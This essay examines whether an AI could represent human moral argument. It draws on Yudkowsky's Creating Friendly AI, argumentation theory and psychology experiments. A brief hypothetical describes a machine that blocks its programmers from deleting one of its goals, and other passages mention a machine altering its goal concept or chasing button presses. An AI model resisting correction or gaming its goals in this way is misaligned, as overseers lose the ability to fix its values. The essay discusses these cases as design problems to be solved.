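# Whether an AI can be given a semantics for human moral argument

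## The question and what a semantics of moral argument must represent

Moral argument is an exchange in which people give and contest reasons for a claim about what ought to be done. They ask for reasons, set one reason against another, object when someone treats like cases differently, and sometimes give up a principle because it leads to a verdict they cannot accept. Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning since Aristotle, and for some decades computer scientists have tried to write parts of it down in a form that a program can use. A semantics for moral argument would be an account of what moral statements mean and what follows from them, in a form that a machine can compute with. The question is whether, and how far, an AI could have such a semantics, and whether it could use it to reach good values.

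The question arises because the simplest form of moral guidance for a machine, a list of approved verdicts, soon fails to cover new cases. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early design for a benevolent AI, illustrates this problem with a traffic controller. Its programmers never state a general rule. They tell it that vehicle 4,383 should travel to its destination at 40 miles per hour, that vehicle 4,384 should do the same, and so on through thousands of cases. Then vehicle 4,145 arrives when the programmers are no longer available to give an instruction. If the machine stores each instruction as a separate fact with no common source, it cannot use the earlier ones to decide this case. It would also have no basis for questioning an instruction to send the new vehicle at 39.

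Yudkowsky thought that most machines would learn the pattern anyway, unless their programmers made a special effort to prevent it. That is plausible for a speed of 40 miles per hour. Moral verdicts are harder, because many different principles fit the same finite list but imply different verdicts on the next case.

A bare list also gives a machine no way to repair a wrong entry. Suppose a programmer calls some action moral because she holds a sound principle and a false belief about the facts. A machine given only her verdict inherits the mistake. If it also has the principle and the belief, it can correct the belief and work out the verdict again. This is why Yudkowsky wanted programmers to hand over their moral beliefs along with the causes of those beliefs, which he called "shapers". This might not work, since the principle may be the faulty part and people often make up their reasons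 after reaching a conclusion, but the machine would at least have reasons to examine.

### Three senses of "semantics"

The word "semantics" has at least three uses in this literature, and it is easy to slide between them.

In the philosopher's sense, a semantics for moral words is an account of what "should", "wrong" or "deserve" means, including whether someone who calls lying wrong is describing a fact, reporting an attitude or issuing something like a command.

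Another concerns consequence, or what follows from a given body of statements. Research on computational argumentation has a technical version of this. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) is a tutorial on a method for building arguments out of premises and rules. Its "semantics" takes a network of arguments, some of which defeat others, and returns the sets of arguments that are free of internal conflict and can answer every attack from outside. The procedure doesn't use any account of what "wrong" means, and it would work the same way on a dispute about where John was on Tuesday morning.

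The third use is peculiar to designs like Yudkowsky's and concerns how a machine treats its own goals. Suppose a machine has three goals that it regards as correct by definition, and its programmers try to delete one. The machine predicts that its later self will pursue all three goals if it blocks the change, but only two if it permits it. Its current goals are the only standard it has, so it judges blocking to be better. Under what Yudkowsky called "external reference semantics", the machine instead treats its present goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, which the programmers know more about than it does. Their correction then counts as evidence, which gives the machine a reason to accept it.

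"Semantics" without a qualifier will refer to the first two together, meaning and consequence. Treating goals as correctable is a separate property, and a machine could have a semantics without it or have it without a semantics.

Even a perfect representation of moral argument would leave open why a machine should act on it, because representing an argument is different from being moved by it. A program might compute that the case for ignoring someone's requests has failed, print the result, and go on ignoring them, since nothing links the result to its choices. A historian can also lay out the reasoning of a creed she does not hold. Yudkowsky observed that people would like a meaning of life "that can be explained to a rock", an argument so good that it would create concern in a mind that had none. His design does not depend on finding one, because the machine starts with some values and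 uses them, together with what it learns about human reasoning, to judge and revise each part.

### The surname argument

One short dispute contains enough of the structure to serve as a test piece. Yudkowsky invented it to bring out the forces behind a moral judgement. (He begins with surnames that end in P and switches, a few lines later, to surnames that start with it. The version below keeps to the latter.)

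1. A proposer suggests that requests from people whose surnames begin with P should count half as much as anyone else's.
2. A respondent refuses to accept this without a reason.
3. The proposer gives one: what she wants matters too, and she will be unhappy in a world where these people are equal citizens.
4. The respondent answers that her unhappiness does not outweigh the equal moral standing of all people.
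5. The proposer tries again: people whose surnames begin with P give 90% of all mime performances, so they deserve what they get.
6. *Added:* the respondent points out that the figure is false.
7. *Added:* the respondent says that even a true figure would not justify penalising those who have never performed.

Yudkowsky stopped at step 5. He remarked that, as far as he knew, the figure was wrong, but he said this as a commentator, and nobody in the dialogue makes the point. The subject is silly enough that hardly anyone has a stake in it, which makes the moves in the argument easy to see.

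Three of the respondent's moves attack different parts of the proposer's arguments, and argumentation research has a name for each. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) defines all three in a proposal for household machines whose decisions affect several people at once. To *rebut* an argument is to argue for the opposite of its conclusion, as step 4 does. To *undermine* it is to attack a premise, as step 6 does. To *undercut* it is to attack the inference from premises to conclusion, as step 7 does. Even if the figure is right, a statistic about a group does not show what any one member of it deserves.

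Undercutting is the least familiar of these, and Modgil and Prakken give an everyday example. Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam this morning. We then learn that John is a suspect in a London robbery and that Jan is his friend. This only removes the support that Jan's word would normally give, and is not evidence that John wasn't in Amsterdam. The distinction matters for a program because, in the system that Marcos-Vidal and colleagues use, a rebuttal fails if the argument it attacks is stronger, while an undercut succeeds without any comparison of strength.

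### Seven features

The surname argument displays seven properties that a representation of moral argument ought to capture.

(1) *Claims need reasons.* At step 2 the respondent notes only that nothing supports the proposal, and the proposer then has to give a reason. Yudkowsky thought that people expect a cause for a decision much as they expect one for a physical event, and that anyone who did not would be easy to exploit, since he would hand over all his money even when told there was no reason to. The reasons people give are often incomplete. Step 5, for example, depends on the unstated premise that giving mime performances is an offence. In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Castagna, Mumford and colleagues (2022), Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli sorts arguments from online ethical debates into standard types. In her worked example, on abortion, she has to supply an unstated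 conclusion before she can classify the argument. A machine would have to fill in such gaps or ask about them.

(2) *Reasons are defeasible.* They hold by default, and further reasons can overturn them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Defeasible Reasoning* defines a defeasible argument as one that is rationally compelling but not deductively valid. Extra premises never remove the conclusion of a deductive proof, but they often remove the conclusion of a moral argument. For example, the proposer's unhappiness is a reason of a sort until the respondent counters it with equal standing. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, whose view the entry describes, holds that a consideration can also lose all its weight or change sides. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but pleasure in other people's suffering counts against it. On that view, the concession in step 4 is too generous,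 because the proposer's distress at other people's equality may never have counted in her favour.

(3) *Universalizability.* A moral difference between two cases must rest on some other relevant difference between them. The proposer brings up mime at step 5 because she needs something about these people that could explain the penalty. Yudkowsky calls the pressure to find such a difference "moral symmetry", and adds that the link from attribute to penalty must itself be general. If mime counts against people with one kind of surname and against nobody else, that exception needs a justification as well. But a general rule can still rest on an irrelevant difference, such as surname. "Halve the requests of everyone whose surname begins with P" is perfectly general, and the proposer could consistently accept it even if her own name were Parker. A program that checks only whether a rule applies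 to everyone of a given description will therefore accept step 1, so it also needs some account of which descriptions are relevant.

(4) *Factual corrections change moral conclusions.* Step 6 contains no moral claim, but it removes the support for one. If a survey of mime artists confirmed the disputed figure, a respondent who relied only on step 6 would have to think again, while one who relied on step 7 would not. A machine therefore has to keep track of which conclusions depend on which facts. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues deliberately leave this out. They recommend entering factual claims as axioms, which nobody can challenge, so that the only disputes in their system are moral ones. That makes the moral part easier to inspect, but ordinary arguments mix factual and moral claims, often in one sentence, as at step 5.

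(5) *Principles and case judgements revise each other.* A principle is a moral claim that covers many cases, and a case judgement is a verdict on one of them. At step 4, the principle of equal standing overrules a proposed verdict about a group. A verdict can also lead people to revise a principle. If equal standing meant that every wish had the same weight, the proposer's wish to see others demoted would count as much as the others' wish not to be demoted. Most people will not accept that verdict, so they refine the principle to say that persons have equal standing, without implying that all their wishes do. Philosophers use "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which principles and verdicts fit together after such mutual adjustment. A machine that could only apply principles to cases would miss the revision of principles in response to verdicts.

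(6) *Moral words keep their meaning* inside "if" and "not", and between people who disagree. The argument "If these people deserve less, their requests should count half; they do deserve less; so their requests should count half" is valid only if "deserve" means the same in both places. Yet someone who says the "if" sentence has not condemned anybody, which is a problem for any theory on which moral words only express the speaker's disapproval. Philosophers call this the embedding problem. Disagreement also requires a shared meaning. If "should" meant "I want", the proposer and the respondent could both be right about their own wishes, and they would have nothing to argue over. In Yudkowsky's example, John Doe says his philosophy is to look out for John Doe, and his listener, Sally Smith, hears advice to look out for Sally Smith. To persuade her of anything else, he must appeal either to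 her own goals or to something that is true for both of them.

(7) *The standards of argument are themselves open to dispute.* People argue about what counts as a reason as well as about who has the better ones. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues take their standards from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for whom an objection must concern the interests of a particular person and must be one that anybody in a similar position could raise. Objections also can't be added together, so a thousand small ones do not outweigh one large one. By these standards step 3 probably fails at the outset, since an aversion to certain surnames is highly idiosyncratic. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, would count the proposer's unhappiness and weigh it against everyone else's. A follower of Scanlon and a utilitarian could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether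 she had given a reason. A machine with either standard built in could take part in the surname argument but not in this dispute about what counts as a reason.

These seven features make up a working test, and there is no agreed definition. Dancy denies that general principles guide moral reasoning, which would leave feature 5 with little content, and a few philosophers deny that universalizability constrains morality. Others might add features, such as the speaker's authority or the role of apology and promise. The test also covers only the structure of how people argue, so a representation could pass every part of it while the machine using it started from terrible premises.

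The steps of the surname argument can be used to test whether a system represents the features on the list. If a system reaches the same conclusion about step 5 when step 6 is deleted from the input, it does not represent factual correction. The same test works for the other steps, although the last three features need extra material: a problem case for the principle of equal standing, an "if" sentence about desert, and a disagreement about whether unhappiness of this kind is a reason.

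## How people argue about morality: the experimental evidence

The seven features describe moral argument in an invented dialogue. Psychologists have tested whether people's judgements behave this way. The answer matters to anyone who wants to encode the practice, because if people reach their verdicts first and find reasons afterwards, a machine can learn from their arguments how they defend their views, but perhaps very little about how they form them.

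### Do reasons drive verdicts?

The best-known evidence that people's moral judgements don't always rest on reasons they can give is *moral dumbfounding*, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues described in an unpublished study in 2000. Dumbfounded people run out of reasons for a moral judgement but stubbornly keep it, with some puzzlement. The standard example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt's team wrote the story to contain no harm. When participants objected, an interviewer played devil's advocate and reminded them that nobody had been hurt.

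The share of participants who said the act was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% at the end. Many of the rest ended by saying that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt concluded that a flash of revulsion produces the verdict and that reasoning supplies a defence later. If he is right, the respondent in the surname argument won't persuade the proposer, who will drop each defeated reason, as she does between steps 3 and 5, and keep her proposal.

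Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the participants had reasons all along and that the interview had made them stop stating those reasons. They first asked 24 undergraduates how believable the story was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them and those close to them. So the objectors may have rejected a premise, as the respondent does at step 6.

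The second study repeated the devil's advocate interview with 28 students, of whom 21 objected to the act. The interviewer told 19 of the objectors that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none of the 19 changed their verdict. The average number of reasons that objectors picked from a list fell from 2.04 to 0.28, and 15 of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. These results resemble dumbfounding, but all 21 then said that they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the experimenters pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 conceded that they had been wrong to withdraw their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressed to answer as if the story were true.

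Some students had even withdrawn reasons that the interviewer's argument did not rebut. "No harm was done" is a good answer to "it will hurt them", but not to "it could have hurt them", because an act can be reckless even if it hurts no one, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. Nor does it answer the claim that incest breaks a moral rule, yet seven of the ten students who had given a reason of that kind also ended up saying they had none.

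For the third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who could be dumbfounded in the strict sense. They surveyed 53 students in sessions weeks apart and found 14 who believed both that what Julie and Mark did was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Ten of these had no objection to what the pair did. The experimenters interviewed the four who objected. One withdrew her verdict, another gave up her principle about harm, and a third said that he had only been reporting what most people think. The last admitted that his views were inconsistent but kept them.

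That gave a dumbfounding rate of 1 in 53. This makes their case look stronger than it is, because 39 of the 53 never met the conditions for being dumbfounded. A fairer figure would be 1 in 14, though 14 people are too few to estimate a rate from. Still, the study shows that the original 68% can't be taken at face value.

*Reasons or rationalizations*, a reply to Royzman's team, objects to excluding everyone who endorsed a reason, because ticking a reason on a list doesn't show that the verdict rests on it. It proposes a stricter test, in which people must also state the reason unprompted and apply it consistently to other cases. Few participants passed, and dumbfounding reappeared. The consistency requirement is close to a test of universalizability, since someone who objects to Julie and Mark because of a risk of emotional harm ought to object to other acts that carry the same risk.

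Haidt and Bjorklund, quoted in the course notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, also found that giving people a distracting mental task increased dumbfounding but did not change their verdicts or their openness to persuasion. If reasoning had produced the verdicts, one might expect the distraction to affect them too, but it seems to have disrupted only people's search for reasons to give.

A more direct approach is to give people reasons and see whether they change their minds. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had participants choose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their chosen option, the other option, or both, and then choose again. Those who read only opposing reasons switched more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the effects were consistently small. Whichever reasons they read, participants were more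 likely to keep their choice than to switch, and the first choice predicted the final one far better than the reasons did. Participants also rated the reasons on their own side more favourably. In a related experiment on political issues, the researchers found the same bias, and many of those who kept their position became more confident after reading reasons for both sides.

These results are less damning than they seem. Experimenters choose dilemmas because the considerations are closely balanced and easy to see, so someone who has already weighed the five lives against the one can reasonably keep her view after reading about them again. The participants also read prepared lists alone, whereas the respondent in the surname argument replies to what the proposer has just said. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning works best in exchanges of this kind. Their chapter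 *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* treats morality as a hard case for that view, since sound moral arguments might fail to persuade people even in such exchanges.

The pessimists have some support from research that does not use a laboratory dilemma with a list attached. Rehren (2020) compared people's moral judgements at different times and found that reasons could not easily explain the changes. On the other side, PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, a news report from January 2025, describes work by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski with samples of 165, 249 and 503 people. Participants who thought about the reasons for their choices gave more weight to moral norms. The experimenters did not control which reasons people thought of, so it is unclear what kind of reasoning produced this effect.

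Together, the studies suggest that reasons influence people's verdicts, usually modestly, and that people are poor at reporting which reasons do so. A machine that learned only from what people say under questioning would get a distorted picture of feature 1. For example, it might infer from Royzman's interviews that his students had no reasons, when they had several but held back out of politeness.

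### Counterexamples, coherence and the order of cases

Verdicts on particular cases seem to change people's principles more easily than reasons change their verdicts. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, used a dilemma called Transplant, in which killing one person and taking his organs would save five dying patients. Nearly everyone thinks killing him would be wrong, but most people also agree that, in matters of life and death, one should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives.

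In the first experiment, 195 online participants judged a series of short stories and then rated their agreement with that principle. One group read Transplant as the last story, while the others never saw it. Participants gave their ratings on a slider without numbers, which made it hard to remember and repeat an earlier answer. About six hours later, 67 of them came back and rated the principle again. Among these 67, those who had read Transplant had at first rated the principle 0.79 standard deviations lower than the others, and the gap was still 0.59 when they returned.

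A second experiment, with 117 people who completed both parts, added groups who rated the principle only after the delay. If one person were picked at random from each added group, the one who had not read Transplant would give the principle the higher rating about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So people had apparently connected the case with the principle while reading the case, without being asked to. This is an example of feature 5, in which a judgement about a case corrects a principle.

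Horne and colleagues compared groups and did not measure agreement with the principle beforehand, so they can't say how many individuals changed their minds. About two thirds of the participants did not return, although their ratings did not differ reliably from those of the participants who did. A more interesting problem is that some people may have agreed to "whatever means necessary" without thinking that it covered killing. For them, Transplant would have clarified the sentence without changing their moral views. Horne's team think that most participants did have killing in mind, but an encoder would need to know whether a given person did, because a change of interpretation and a change of principle call for different updates.

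A counterexample that works as evidence should also have the same effect whenever people encounter it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this on professional philosophers in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), using two well-known cases. In one, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Philosophers who saw the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike. The order even affected whether they later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

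Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied the problem again in 2015, this time making some participants wait and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case. Neither this nor expertise on the issues in question reduced the effect, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than other academics.

This makes the Transplant result harder to interpret. Reading one case lowered people's confidence in a principle, as a counterexample should. But a case where sacrificing one person seems right might have raised their confidence, and if they had read both, the result might have depended on which came first. A program that revised its principles after every case would have the same defect, because the principles it ended up with could depend on the order of the cases.

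One explanation is that people try to make all their beliefs about a case fit together at once. Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell proposed this in *Deontological Coherence* (2016), a review of research on everyday moral reasoning. They hold that rights and duties are central to this reasoning, and that a duty can settle someone's verdict, which can in turn change how strongly they believe in the duty. In Holyoak's earlier work on an invented legal dispute, people's opinions about separate points had similarly shifted to fit the side they eventually favoured.

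The same process can distort factual beliefs. In *Moral Coherence Processes*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue that moral judgement is highly susceptible to motivated reasoning, and that people often recruit principles that suit what they already feel. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) describe the search for coherence as generally useful but easily biased when some beliefs in the network are wrong or carry too much weight. A proposer who already dislikes people whose surnames begin with P will find it easier to believe that they give 90% of all mime performances. This is feature 4 in reverse, since the moral conclusion changes the supposed fact. A machine that copied human coherence-seeking without protecting its factual beliefs would do the same.

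### "What if everyone did that?"

People often object to an act that does no harm by itself on the grounds that it would be harmful if everybody did it. Sydney Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied this in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020). In one of their stories, people fish in a lake, and a more effective hook comes on the market. The lake can support a few people using it, but if many do, the fish will die out. One person wants to use the hook, and the experimenters varied how many others would also like to.

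Participants judged it less acceptable for him to use the hook when many others were interested, even though his own use would do no damage. Children showed a comparable pattern. In a computational model of this reasoning, the acceptability of an action depends on what would happen if everyone who wanted to do it felt free to. Counting only those who want to act avoids the conclusion that nobody may become a dentist because we would all starve if everyone did. The model predicted participants' judgements better than alternatives based only on outcomes or only on rules.

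This differs from the universalizability in feature 3, despite the similar name. The proposer's rule about surnames can satisfy feature 3, but Levine's question is a stronger challenge to it. If everyone who disliked some group of surnames felt free to discount requests from people with those surnames, most people would eventually lose out, probably including her. The seven steps of the surname argument don't include this question, but a respondent could easily add it.

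Levine's experiments are also useful for encoding moral argument in an AI because they specify the reasoning precisely enough to run as a program. But they cover only the narrow class of cases where no harm occurs until enough people join in, so they don't show that people ask "What if everyone did that?" when considering a lie or a broken promise.

### Does argument change conduct?

People can concede an argument without changing their behavior. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether ethics classes change what students do outside the laboratory. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. The students read an article on their topic, could watch a video, and met for a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then examined 13,642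 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students.

Before the teaching, 52% of the meat group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat, and afterwards 45% did. In the charity group, the figure was 52% both times. In the meat group, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. In a follow-up study in 2021 with 730 students, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%, while it stayed constant in a comparison group.

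This is good evidence because it rests on purchases rather than students' reports about themselves. It shows that teaching changed behaviour, but not quite that argument did. The students also met classmates and a teaching assistant, and some may have learned for the first time how factory farms work. That would be a factual correction, like step 6, with no change in their moral views.

*Engaging Charitable Giving*, by Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May, reports four experiments comparing the effects of arguments and stories on giving. Online participants read a philosophical argument for giving, a story about a child whom donations had helped, both, or an unrelated text. In three of the experiments, participants had a chance of winning $10 and could promise part of it to charity. The story raised the average amount promised by about $1 over the control groups, and so did some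 of the arguments. An argument can therefore increase giving, but a story without one does so at least as reliably.

### What the evidence leaves unspecified

Experiments put people in situations that researchers design. Collections of real disputes could show which moves people make on their own. Researchers at the University of Dundee have annotated episodes of *Moral Maze*, a BBC radio debate programme, marking where one statement supports another or conflicts with it. *Scruples*, which Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi published in 2021, contains 32,000 accounts of real situations from an internet forum, with 625,000 judgements by readers about who was in the wrong. Another source is the online debates that Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli uses for her examples in the handbook edited by Castagna and colleagues.

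The radio annotations record the structure of arguments, but the speakers are practised debaters trying to win. The forum judgements come from a much wider public, but a tally of verdicts doesn't show which reason persuaded whom. A more useful collection would mark every rebuttal, undercut and factual correction in each dispute, and record what each person believed before and after. No large collection of moral disputes seems to have all of this.

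It is also unclear how much of the practice is universal. The participants in Royzman's studies were undergraduates taking psychology courses, and those in Horne's were online workers paid a small fee to judge short stories. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) put trolley cases to 70,000 people in 42 countries and found that diverting the trolley was judged more acceptable than pushing the man in every country, though the size of the difference varied. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2023) found dumbfounding in Chinese and Indian samples, though its frequency also varied. But these studies concern verdicts and the failure to defend them. They provide little evidence about whether people everywhere answer a bad reason by attacking the inference, or think that a principle should give way to a counterexample. Those could be habits that people learn in academic seminars.

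Even a complete description of how people argue about morality would leave open what to build into an AI. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, argue against copying human judgements, because these reflect limits of time, memory and attention that a machine need not share. They distinguish the *breadth* of moral thinking (how many beings and relationships it represents separately) from its *depth* (how far it follows the consequences of an act). People have to trade one for the other, but a machine with more computing power could have more of both. Kanwal and colleagues would measure the machine's errors against an ideal reasoner with no limits.

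The difficulty lies in the ideal, which in their mathematics maximises a sum of welfare over time, with later welfare counting for less. They say they are not arguing for any particular values, and one could define the welfare function in many ways. But whoever defines it has to decide whether the proposer's unhappiness at other people's equality counts for anything. She and the respondent are arguing about this at steps 3 and 4, and more breadth and depth would not settle it.

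Some errors in people's moral reasoning can be corrected without appealing to an outside ideal. Feature 3 already rules out letting the order in which a philosopher reads two cases affect the verdict, because that order is not a difference between the cases. It also rules out rating a reason more highly because it supports one's own side. A machine could avoid these errors and still be said to reason as people think they should.

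Other corrections are harder to justify. Two of the students Royzman's team interviewed found that their verdict on Julie and Mark conflicted with their principle about harm. Both became consistent, one by giving up the verdict and the other by giving up the principle. Anyone building a corrected version of moral argument would have to say which of them reasoned better, and the experiment doesn't show that.

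## Creating Friendly AI: giving a machine the causes of moral beliefs

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, "semantics" means how a machine regards its own goals. It might regard them as fixed, as guesses about something outside itself, or as the product of a history that may have gone wrong. An account of what moral statements mean is a different thing, but Yudkowsky thought the two were connected. In *Re: QUES: CFAI*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that programmers must teach the AI how moral argument works, "in a semantics rich enough to represent all the structural properties thereof".

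Yudkowsky gave his reason in the same message. He wanted to ensure that it didn't matter who built the AI, whereas the popular question was how to stop an AI from turning on its makers. Two teams with different moral views should be able to follow the same procedure and end up with the same good AI. He therefore proposed a "Law of Programmer Symmetry", under which programmers should use only methods they would be comfortable seeing another team use. This rules out programmers typing in their own ethics, however good, because the other team would type in theirs.

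Yudkowsky used "Friendliness" to mean the right goal, whatever it turns out to be. His provisional description of it centred on fulfilling people's requests and respecting their choices, but he wanted the method to work even if that description was wrong. The design has three layers, and each layer after the first is meant to correct errors that the earlier ones can't.

### Goals as hypotheses

The first layer is external reference, under which the machine treats its goals as hypotheses, approximate descriptions of something outside itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* contrasts this with two alternatives. A machine that aimed at whatever its concept of Friendliness contained could succeed by replacing the contents with something easier. A machine that aimed at a fixed description, such as "fulfil requests and respect choices", would gain nothing by such tampering, but it would resist improvements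 to the description, like the machine with three fixed goals. External reference gives the machine a reason to reject tampering and accept correction, because only correction carries information about the thing outside.

Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of producing a future that fits the current description of the goal, and the description has a 90% chance of being right. If a future that fits a wrong description counts as a failure, the plan's chance of achieving the real goal is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

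For most decisions the second factor makes no difference. A rival plan with an 80% chance of fitting the description scores 72%, so the better plan stays ahead, just as it would if the description were certain. The factor matters when an action affects what the machine can learn. If questions to the programmers could produce a description with a 99% chance of being right, a plan that fitted it equally well would score about 89%, and a machine that lost contact with them would lose the chance of that higher score. The machine can work this out without knowing what is wrong with its present description. Yudkowsky also considers a machine that is unsure whether Friendliness is X or Y. It has a 90% chance of choosing the right one if it asks, whichever that is, and a 50% chance if it doesn't.

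The programmers' remarks then work as evidence. In his example, the machine starts out 90% confident that some action is Friendly. It expects the programmers to mislabel actions very rarely, and to comment on bad ones more readily than on good ones. Out of 100,000 imagined cases, it expects these:

| | Programmer approves | Programmer objects | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
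| Action is not Friendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Resulting chance that it is Friendly | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

A single objection overturns the machine's initial confidence almost completely, and silence counts slightly in the action's favour.

These figures depend on the machine's belief that its programmers know about Friendliness and report it honestly, and it got that belief from the programmers. Yudkowsky thought this circularity was harmless if the belief was true, but the dependence limits how confident the machine can be. If it reads about human nature and concludes there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers are deluded about their own reliability, nothing they type can raise its confidence in a statement above 99.8%. Catching them in a deliberate lie would damage its trust much more, since people who lie about one thing may also lie about how to detect lies.

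He also warned that attaching numbers to goals doesn't make the numbers probabilities. If pressing a button raises the strength of a goal, a machine may come to pursue button presses. To avoid that, the machine has to treat the programmers' remarks as caused by their knowledge of something else, so it needs some account of what they know and how they came to know it.

### What people appeal to when they argue

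Yudkowsky looked for that account in ordinary moral argument. He attributed the pressure towards moral symmetry to the human habit of expecting causes and to evolution, which shaped people both to persuade others and to resist persuasion. Speakers and listeners therefore both tend towards reasons anybody could accept.

The result is a way of speaking that *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* calls the semantics of objectivity. People argue that a moral claim is true or false without appealing to anything their listener would regard as merely personal. "I don't like olives" is a good reason when friends are choosing a pizza. In a moral argument, that preference would need support from something more general. The proposer seems to know this even at step 3, where she says that she will be unhappy and also that what she wants matters, which implies something about everyone who wants things.

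This account describes how people phrase moral claims and leaves open whether any of those claims are objectively true. The shared standards behind them could be local custom, human nature or moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. Yudkowsky did argue that a relativist who publicly attacks a principle as arbitrary has already accepted the convention, since the attack relies on the audience's shared dislike of arbitrariness. He admitted that this argument does not work against relativists who keep their opinions to themselves.

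He also thought people process statements containing "should" with the same mental machinery they use for statements of fact. This would explain why they expect morality to be as coherent as the physical world, and why facts often come up in moral disputes, like the mime statistic at step 5.

### Shapers and anchors

The second layer consists of shapers, the causes that the machine learns along with the programmers' moral beliefs. The principle of equal standing is a shaper, moral symmetry is one of the causes behind it, and the habit of expecting causes for things is deeper still. Shapers can support or discredit each other. People are usually content to hold a belief that spread because its supporters could defend it to anyone, but they grow suspicious of one that spread through hatred and fear.

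Shapers, such as moral symmetry, affect only which goals the machine adopts and are not additional goals. If moral symmetry were a goal, the machine could serve it by, for example, giving everybody the same surname.

Suppose a programmer makes the proposer's argument in earnest. The machine looks for the causes of her belief that these requests should count half as much and finds two: the principle that people who perform mime in public deserve less, and the belief that people whose surnames begin with P give 90% of the performances. It checks the second belief, finds that it is false, and works out the verdict again from the principle and the true figure. If these people perform no more mime than anyone else, the principle no longer supports the proposal. The machine can reach this conclusion even if the programmer never notices her mistake.

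The correction, however, leaves the principle about mime in place, so the machine should now discount requests from anybody who performs mime, whatever their surname, which nobody in the dialogue proposed. To avoid this, the machine needs other shapers that count against the principle, and it may not have them. The design handles step 7 better, because moral symmetry, as Yudkowsky worded it, requires exceptional treatment to follow from an exceptional attribute of the individual, and a statistic about a group is not an attribute of each member.

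The belief about mime may also have had nothing to do with the proposal. The proposer made the proposal at step 1 and mentioned mime only after her first reason had failed. If she simply dislikes these people, correcting the figure won't change the real cause, and the machine ought to trace the verdict to her dislike and discount it. The machine therefore has to distinguish the causes of a verdict from excuses for it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* suggests asking probing questions, reasoning from known facts about people and, if the AI is a superintelligence, scanning the brain harmlessly. Asking questions is the only one of these methods that doesn't need great intelligence, but the experiments on dumbfounding show how badly people can report their own reasons.

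Yudkowsky thought people's tendency to rationalise helped to explain why their stated standards were so good. People can usually talk their way out of acting on their principles, so evolution could give them generous ones without much harm to their reproductive success. A machine that acquired the principles without the ability to rationalise would be much more altruistic than its teachers. If he is right, it matters less that people often defend verdicts they reached by other means, because the machine can learn the standards they appeal to. But when someone offers an excuse for penalising a group of people, the machine has to treat it as poor evidence of why she wants to penalise them and good evidence of what she accepts as a justification. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how it would keep these two uses separate.

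Programmers will sometimes hold a conviction they can't fully explain. The machine then stores an *anchor*, which points to whatever was going on in the programmer's mind when she stated the conviction. If the reasons she gave turn out to be bad, the machine still gives the conviction some weight while it looks for better ones. For example, the students in the dumbfounding interviews objected to the case of the siblings Julie and Mark but couldn't defend their objection. A machine that stored the objection as an anchor would not conclude that they had no reasons. It might eventually find that the objection came from a sensible belief about risk, or only from disgust, which other shapers could reject.

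Both the machine and its programmers can misuse anchors. The machine might treat an anchor as a target and accept any argument that reaches it, so Yudkowsky insisted that an anchor refers only to the causes that were really present. Programmers might anchor everything that makes them nervous. The machine would then infer that nervousness was the common cause, and it would discount all those anchors together if it had independent grounds for thinking the nervousness misplaced.

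### Correcting the design itself

Shapers help a machine correct what its programmers told it, but not a badly built goal system or a mistake in the idea of shapers itself. Yudkowsky's third layer, causal validity, is meant to handle these errors. The machine treats its entire design, including its code, as the result of a process that may not have gone as its makers intended.

In his example, someone is typing "friendly" and a stray "q" appears after the "r". The typist deletes the "q" and carries on, unless there is some reason to think that "frqendly" is an improvement. Bugs are similar errors that come between what a programmer intended and the code she wrote, as are designs that don't do what their designers imagined. Programmers could start teaching the machine this idea with real typing errors. When one of them types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects it, the machine learns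 to distinguish what she typed from what she meant.

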